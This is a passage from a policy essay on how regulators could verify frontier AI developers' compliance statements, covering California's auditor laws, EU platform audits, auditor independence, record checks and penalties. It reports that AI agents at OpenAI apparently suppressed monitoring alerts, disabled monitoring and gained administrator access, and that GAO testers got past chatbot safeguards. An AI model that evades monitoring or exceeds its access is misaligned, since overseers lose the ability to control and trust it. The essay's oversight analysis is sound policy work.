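None of this yet lets a regulator tell a competent validator from an incompetent one. California passed two laws on September 9, 2026 that address this. SB 813 will let the state designate IVOs, much as the federal government would license them under the FRONTIER Act, and AB 1405 will create a public register of AI auditors, but neither law requires a developer to hire an IVO or an auditor.

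| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify auditors with proven expertise in AI risk | Register everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law |
| For auditors | Voluntary | Compulsory for anyone offering such audits |
| For developers | No duty to hire an IVO | No duty to have an audit |
| Key date | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Register due by, and compulsory from, January 1, 2029 |
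| Sanction | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), as enacted, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish application requirements, designation criteria and withdrawal procedures. The law sets no date for the first designation. Applicants must describe their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. The agency must consider whether they have the right experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of their clients' control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, provided the fee does not depend on the result.

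The legislature cut the bill back heavily. Under one version described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified developer was sued over harm from its model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This is an improvement, because a presumption would have made a lenient verifier extremely valuable to a developer. A later version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have had a new state commission publish two sets of standards, one for compliance with California law and a more demanding one for safety. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency must gather views on standards through working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and report the findings to the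 legislature.

AB 1405 requires less of auditors before they start work but applies to more of them. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer had followed its framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. The definition probably excludes reviews like METR's, which assess a risk argument.

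To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard procedures. The law does not require an examination, and the state must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement. An officer could truthfully describe her auditor as "registered with the State of California", but readers might take this for a mark of quality.

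The duties that apply after registration are more useful. The auditor's report must give the scope and results, suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and describe whether the client followed its internal safety standards. It must also identify anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access, such as a developer's refusal to hand over its test logs. The auditor must keep the documents behind the results for ten years, which Illinois does not require.

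Under the final law, auditors must also sign and date a statement that they conducted the audit according to the law's requirements, which include independence, competence and the disclosure of gaps. An auditor who hid a conflict of interest would therefore be signing a false statement. The signature does not certify that the client complied. An earlier version of the bill would have required auditors to certify only that the audit was complete.

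The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on reports and independence, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids overlapping rules, but it also means that the firms most likely to win large contracts will answer mainly to a board with little experience with AI.

Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce raised the same objection about missing standards that trade groups made in Illinois, and warned that a register without them would create distrust, according to Citizen Portal. The final law only partly addresses this objection. Auditors must follow widely recognized standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so where none exist they can choose their own methods if they disclose them to the state. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost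 $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The state can recover its reasonable costs through registration fees, but those could be high if only a few dozen auditors register.

### What happened when Europe required platform audits

The EU already requires private audits of some technology that outsiders find hard to inspect. Its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia's auditor was a smaller specialist company, Holistic AI.

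The auditors reached a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative on each legal duty. Under the Commission's rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so many platforms received a negative opinion even though their auditors found that they met most of their duties.

This is encouraging in one respect, since the auditors were willing to find fault with the platforms that had chosen and paid them. But a platform that had made one significant mistake would receive the same overall opinion as one that had neglected half the law. The Illinois standard of substantial compliance could instead hide small lapses. In both places, readers need the list of individual findings.

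Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, because the Commission might soon contradict them, but it left gaps in the audits where regulators were most worried. If Illinois had required an audit of OpenAI this year, an auditor might have been equally reluctant to judge the safeguards at issue in California's lawsuit.

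Researchers had raised concerns about auditors before the first reports. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) argued in *Taming the Few* that auditors could become captive to the few very large platforms that hired them. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) feared in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms would reduce ambitious methods for studying algorithms to standardized checks, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines would weaken them further.

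The second warning looks better founded so far. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, but doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. Where the law was vague, auditors often judged a platform by its own interpretation of its duties. It is much easier to confirm that a company held a risk assessment meeting than to find out whether its recommendations harm teenagers. Auditors of frontier developers will face the same temptation, perhaps more strongly, because the developer both writes and interprets the framework.

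### Who pays, who moves and who controls access

The company being audited usually pays the auditor. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a candid audit could have lost the firm both fees. The Digital Services Act forbids auditors from selling related services to a platform for a year before and after an audit. AB 1405 forbids auditors from evaluating their own work, and Illinois and New York restrict financial interests between auditors and the companies they audit.

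Professional rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. To stay below 15 percent, a firm would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, and there may be fewer than seven frontier developers for all the auditors to share. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher, though a firm could also reduce each developer's share of its fees by auditing smaller AI companies.

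Donations are one alternative, and they can support critical work, as they do at METR. But they would be an unreliable way to fund audits that the law requires every year. Donors can also have conflicts of interest. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage regards these gifts as a sign that insiders want more accountability. He may well be right, but the institute's views on how to audit those companies will be more credible if it keeps disclosing the gifts.

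Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy, without choosing among them. Insurers have reason to want accurate reports because they pay for accidents, but only up to the policy limit. An insurer that would pay at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it has little reason to pay an auditor to study the difference.

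The best evidence favors paying validators from a common fund. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on randomly selected plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. These changes were made together, so the fund may not explain all of the improvement. Judgments about a model's safeguards are also harder to recheck than pollution readings, but whether a team ran a promised test on the released model is almost as easy to recheck, so this system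 could work well for that.

Staff movement is harder to prevent because so few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, with 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Many of the most qualified candidates have worked at a frontier developer, and some still own its shares, which are hard to sell quickly while the company is private. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor should hold no shares in the client, but that recent employees could advise on narrow technical questions.

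AB 1405 deals with only half of this movement. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit who worked on the same subject for the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law, as published by CalMatters, only forbids them to seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is under way, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and apply to the company days later. A longer ban would discourage some talented people from becoming auditors, but it still seems justified for a lead auditor who signs the report.

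Developers can also put pressure on evaluators they don't pay. In a voluntary arrangement, a company that dislikes a report can decline to share its next model, and an evaluator without models to test has little to publish. Evaluators have also reported practical problems with access, including strict limits on how many questions they could send and model updates during an evaluation that made earlier results useless.

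A legal right of access, like the one Illinois will give its auditors, removes much of this pressure. Brundage and colleagues would also borrow a rule from accounting, under which an auditor who is refused access without a good reason should draw an unfavorable conclusion instead of leaving the subject out. For voluntary work, they favor standard contracts that prevent a company from shopping for an agreeable evaluator. METR, AVERI, SecureBio and other organizations formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard covers access, independence and the disclosure of financial ties. Evaluators have more bargaining power when they insist on the same terms, although a developer can still look for someone outside the forum.

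## How a regulator could check a signed statement

A validator checks only what it was asked to check, so an official who receives a signed statement has to decide how far to believe the rest. Suppose SB 1047 had become law and an official in the California Attorney General's office had received Tarn Hollow AI's hypothetical statement about its model Corvid-3. The official could check it in seven ways, starting with the easiest.

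| Check | Access | Skill | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The statement | A careful clerk | An hour |
| Consistency with published documents | The company's public documents | A reader who knows how developers describe models and tests | Three days |
| Calls to the named validators | Contact details, and validators who are free to talk | Someone who knows what to ask about a test | A day |
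| Demand for records | Legal power to compel the company | A lawyer and an engineer | 8 person-weeks |
| Interviews | Willing witnesses, or power to compel testimony | An investigator whom the engineer has briefed | 4 person-weeks |
| Repeat testing | The released model, with safeguards on and off, and the original questions | Specialists in biology or cybersecurity | 10 person-weeks |
| Inspection on site | A right of entry | All of these people | 8 person-weeks |

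The effort estimates are guesses, but the work would certainly grow once the official began to compel people to cooperate, because the company's lawyers would get involved.

### Reading and telephoning

Corvid-3's statement passes most of the completeness check. The chief technology officer signed it 25 days after the release, within the 30-day limit, and attached the evaluator's contact details. But sentence 6 gives the number of biological questions but not the results, so the official should write back and ask for them. This check finds only missing information, so it would not catch a dishonest officer who filled in every part of the form. Its main use is to commit the company to details that a later check could prove false.

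Next, the official compares the statement with the company's public documents. A complaint against OpenAI shows what this can reveal. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to rate each new model on a scale of one to three in each of four risk categories: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The ratings determine which safeguards the company must apply. In September the Midas Project, the watchdog behind the earlier Codex complaint, alleged that OpenAI had published no such ratings for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*.

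OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. Anyone can check whether the published documents contain the promised ratings. It is harder to judge whether ratings under the older framework are an acceptable substitute. OpenAI's answer is weakest on loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk separately.

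Comparing a company's documents will not reveal a mistake that appears in all of them. For example, the system card and the compliance statement will agree with each other if both rely on the same incorrect memo.

The official then calls Pell Street Labs, the evaluator named in sentence 7. He should ask which model version it examined, whether it saw the original test logs, and what it disagreed with. The answers could show that the officer exaggerated the evaluator's role, but the evaluator cannot report on records it never saw.

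Pell Street may also be reluctant to talk. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Pell Street would still be bound by any nondisclosure agreement it had signed, so the official might need a subpoena to get a full answer.

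### Demanding the records

If the official suspected that Tarn Hollow's staff had tested a version from April instead of the one the company released on May 11, he would ask for the test log, the log of model versions and the release record. He would also ask for the file-access log, to see whether the officer had opened the test report.

Developers could make the version check much easier by recording a *hash* of each model, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the file of the model's trained parameters. Changing even one parameter changes the hash. If the company put the tested model's hash in the test log and the released model's hash in the release record, the official would only have to compare the two strings.

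A mismatch between hashes would not prove that the models differed in a way that mattered, since compressing a model to reduce its running costs also changes its hash. Because the company calculates the hashes, an official who suspected fraud would have to recalculate them from the model files.

Getting records can take months. Several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 4, 2026, two weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) had to rely on public reporting for its account of the attack. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September. When the state sued in November, OpenAI still had not answered the Attorney General's detailed questions about the incidents in which the company lost control of its agents, according to the Attorney General's office in The Vanguard USA's *California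 AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

The records needed to check a statement may not exist. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the California, New York and Illinois laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep or what investigation must follow.

AI agents might also have altered the records. The Associated Press reported that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. International Business Times UK reported that the state also alleges agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. An administrator can often edit or delete logs, so the official should ask for a copy kept on a system the agents could not reach.

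### Choosing which steps to check

Suppose Tarn Hollow's protocol requires 200 steps before a release and the official has time to trace 30 of them. If the staff skipped 10 steps and he picks his 30 at random, each skipped step has about a 15 percent chance of being in his sample. The chance that he misses all ten is

(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (161/191) ≈ 0.19,

so he finds at least one about 81 percent of the time. If the staff skipped only two steps, the chance that he misses both is (170/200) × (169/199), or about 72 percent, and he finds one only 28 percent of the time.

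| Steps skipped, out of 200 | Chance that 30 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 51 |
| 2 | 28% | 155 |
| 1 | 15% | 190 |

Random checks are good at catching a company that is careless throughout, but they are likely to miss the more worrying case of a company that skipped only the test that would have delayed its release.

The official should therefore choose most of his checks by importance. Suppose 20 of the 200 steps bear directly on whether the model was safe to release, such as the biological test and the check that the filters were on. He could trace all 20 and pick another 10 at random from the remaining 180. If both skipped steps were among the important ones, he would examine them. If both were minor, his chance of finding at least one would fall from 28 to 11 percent, which is an acceptable loss. The ten random checks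 are worth keeping because a company that knew which steps he would trace could neglect all the others.

These figures hold only if he recognizes a skipped step when he sees it. Neither method would catch a forged log entry unless he compared it with something the forger did not control, such as the evaluator's own copy.

### Interviews, repeat tests and inspections

Interviews work best after the records arrive, because the investigator then knows which answers to expect. The officer wrote in sentence 5 that she had questioned the head of testing about every recorded departure from the protocol. If the log lists six departures, the investigator could ask the head of testing which ones she raised, and then ask her separately. If he remembers only two and she cannot describe the others, the sentence is probably false. The test staff might also mention an objection that nobody wrote down.

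*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers interviews as a way for countries to check each other's AI development. It finds them relatively simple and well precedented, but of unclear effectiveness, because that depends on whether the people involved can lie undetected. Interviews also miss honest mistakes that everybody shares, such as when a whole team wrongly believes that it tested the May version.

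A regulator could check a signed statement by repeat testing, which does not depend on anyone's memory. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office covertly tested four widely used chatbots. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information useful for planning an attack, in less than 12 hours of testing each. The office agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time and included too few trials to be statistically significant or to compare the products.

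One such success against Corvid-3 would not contradict Tarn Hollow's officer, who warned in sentence 4 that a user might defeat the filters. To test her account of the evidence, the official would have to repeat some of the company's 1,200 questions under the same conditions. If the company had told him that the filters failed on 1 percent of the questions, a random 200 should produce about two failures. Ten or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The company would have to explain such a result, perhaps by showing that a later update had weakened the filters.

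Even a perfect match would not prove that the staff ran the tests in May, because a company could make up a favorable score that turns out to be right.

On site, inspectors can look for records that the company did not hand over. They can check the filter settings, question staff who had no time to rehearse, and watch an engineer retrieve the test log from the original system. But they cannot see what happened before they arrived unless somebody recorded it, and a company with a week's notice can prepare. Inspectors may also see trade secrets or weapons information, so they need strict security.

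SB 53 gives officials no right to enter a developer's offices. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft proposals for placing a designated verification organization inside each frontier company to conduct regular audits, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Unlike a visiting inspector, a resident verifier could notice three extra weeks of training as it happened. But verifiers who work beside the company's engineers for years may stop asking awkward questions, so the state would probably need to rotate them.

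### Comparing the statement with other reports

Companies also file documents for other purposes, and these may contradict a compliance statement because their authors were not thinking about it.

According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), an incident report under SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short, plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Suppose Tarn Hollow had reported in late May that a user defeated Corvid-3's filters by a method its testers had already tried. The officer's claim in sentence 4, that the filters were most likely to fail against a method the testers had not tried, would look doubtful.

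There may be few such reports, because SB 53 sets a high bar for what companies must report, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong. State officials have since recommended widening reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

Summaries of risk from internal use could expose a different falsehood. If Tarn Hollow's engineers had used Corvid-3 internally in April and the company's summary described it as able to plan an attack on a power grid, sentence 2 of the statement would be false. Under SB 53, however, the Office of Emergency Services would hold the summary, and it has no duty to show it to the Attorney General. The official would have to know that the summary might help and persuade the office to share it.

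The official can compare a statement with the company's statements from earlier years, which are easier to get. If the company used 1,200 biological questions one year and 300 the next without changing its protocol, the official should ask why. Identical paragraphs about two very different models would suggest that nobody had redone the analysis.

Later disclosures can also show that an earlier statement was incomplete without showing that anyone lied. After reviewing its models' past activity, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An officer who signed a list of known incidents before that review could have left out these interactions in good faith.

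### Employees who report a false statement

An employee can tell an official which of ten thousand log entries to request. In California, officials may depend on such tips. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will rest on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" held by the Attorney General.

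SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and developers must tell these employees about their rights. Large frontier developers must also set up an internal process for reporting risks and suspected violations and for giving updates on them, according to Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025). If an engineer used this process to report that the team had tested the wrong version, a signing officer who received the report could no longer say that she had no way of knowing.

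A protected employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company, but no private citizen can sue over a breach of SB 53's safety duties, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) also exempts employees' reports to the state from public records requests, so a company cannot use such a request to identify who reported it.

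The definition leaves out many people who might know about a false statement. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the state's November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. Illinois will protect a similarly narrow group starting in January 2027. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, already covers former employees and independent contractors.

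Legal protection helps only if somebody knows about the problem and is willing to report it. Baker and colleagues noted that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 20 people know about a skipped test and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If only three people know, the chance is about 14 percent. Employees are therefore more likely to expose a practice that a whole department knows about than a number that one manager changed the night before the release.

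### Whether the penalty deters

A company that considers only the fine will compare the gain from breaking the rule with the *expected penalty*:

chance of detection × chance of proof × fine.

Suppose the official finds the skipped steps 28 percent of the time, as in the random check with two skipped steps, and can prove a violation in half of those cases. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is 0.28 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $140,000. A company with yearly revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much in about two and a half hours. It takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, and a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in under half an hour.

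These penalties seem small for companies of this size, although Jones Day called them "steep". If completing a test would delay a release by a week and cost the company $5 million in profit, the maximum fine of $1 million would be less than the gain from skipping the test, even if the state were certain to detect and prove the violation. With a 14 percent chance of detection and proof, the fine would have to be about $36 million to offset that gain. The state could try to count one skipped test as several violations, for example by also charging the company with making a false statement about it, but three maximum fines would total only $3 million.

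Damage to the company's reputation could be far more expensive. If a proven violation would lose it $100 million in contracts, a 14 percent chance of that happening is an expected loss of $14 million, well above the $5 million gain. This deterrent depends on customers hearing about the violation and caring, so a regulator that settles quietly gives up most of the deterrent.

A signature adds a personal financial risk. SB 53 does not fine individual officers, but an executive whose false statement became public might lose a job worth $3 million to her. At the same 14 percent chance, her expected loss is $420,000, and she may gain little from releasing the model a week earlier. She might therefore refuse to sign even when the company could expect to profit from taking the risk. The risk deters her only if the board would dismiss her, and a board that had pressed her to hurry might not.

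### Checking claims about computing power

Some claims are about computing power rather than test results. A developer might claim that its model is exempt because it used fewer than 10^26 operations, or that training stopped before the safety tests began.

An official can estimate the total from ordinary business records:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training.

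Suppose a company used 20,000 chips for 120 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, they would have performed about 2.1 × 10^26 operations. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and they might achieve only 35 to 50 percent of full speed. The total would then be between 7.3 × 10^25 and 1.04 × 10^26, so a regulator could not tell from these records whether the model was above or below the 10^26 threshold. The records would still easily disprove a claim that training used only 10^25 operations.

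An official can make a second estimate of the training computation from the model's size and the amount of text used to train it. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each *token*, or fragment of text, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations. Both estimates rely on figures from the company, but invoices, electricity bills and cloud contracts give the official some outside evidence for the number of chips and the dates.

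Baker and colleagues examined technical methods that would not require such trust. The methods were meant for rival countries that might hide violations from each other, and for computing that keeps thousands of chips running for months. Chips with built-in security features could log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. *Network taps*, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, could check whether the work matched what the company declared. Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing a data center had done, and inspectors could rerun parts of the declared training to see whether the results matched and the totals added up.

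These methods were far from routine use when the paper appeared in July 2025. Many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them, and Baker and colleagues expected the chip and sensor methods to remain open to evasion until research made substantial progress. One unsolved problem is estimating what share of top speed a given training run should achieve, the same difficulty that made the estimate from business records so wide. Another is detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. Whistleblower programs and interviews, by contrast, need little preparation.

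A state official has an easier task than a rival country, because a court can order a company to produce its records and punish it for destroying them. The technical methods may also be too coarse to detect the falsehood that matters most here, since a team could retrain a model in three weeks on a few hundred chips, far below the scale the paper considered. Baker and colleagues also stress that proving how much computing a model used does not show that limiting computing makes anyone safer.

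### Who would do the checking

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports, the Government Operations Agency will handle auditors, and the Attorney General brings any lawsuits. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticized SB 53 for having no dedicated regulator. A proposed ballot measure would create one, an independent California AI Safety Commission, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026).

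None of the responsible offices in California, New York or Illinois appears to have published a budget or staff count for checking frontier developers. The federal testing center, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A state could not count on borrowing federal experts for repeat testing.

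The guesses in the table of checks can be used to estimate the staff a state would need. If ten developers each filed two statements a year, reading them all, comparing them with public documents and calling the validators would take about 16 person-weeks. Five officials, each working 45 weeks a year, would then have time for about seven full investigations at 30 person-weeks each. The agency could choose most of these by risk and one or two at random, for the same reason that an official mixes targeted and random checks within one investigation.

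In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the prospect of AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies early choices that will shape the law for years, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

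An official can compare a signed statement with a detailed framework but learns little from a vague one, and incident reports help to check a statement only if someone reads them. But Americans for Responsible Innovation was right that SB 53 provides no routine verification. "Trust but verify" is a more accurate description of what Carnegie's writers want the law to become than of what officials can do under it now.

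The report's list of contributors also shows how few experts there are. Since working on the report, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. The state will have to compete for people with this knowledge with the companies it checks.

California's Government Operations Agency proposed a larger change that same month. It recommended that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI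 models*. The state would also consider assigning the verifiers itself, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one.

This would give officials much of the access they now lack, and outside specialists would do the most expensive work. Mondaq reported that Newsom's September order had already moved some deadlines under the state's two new auditor laws forward by about a year. The recommendations are not binding, but legislators can begin introducing bills to enact them on December 7.
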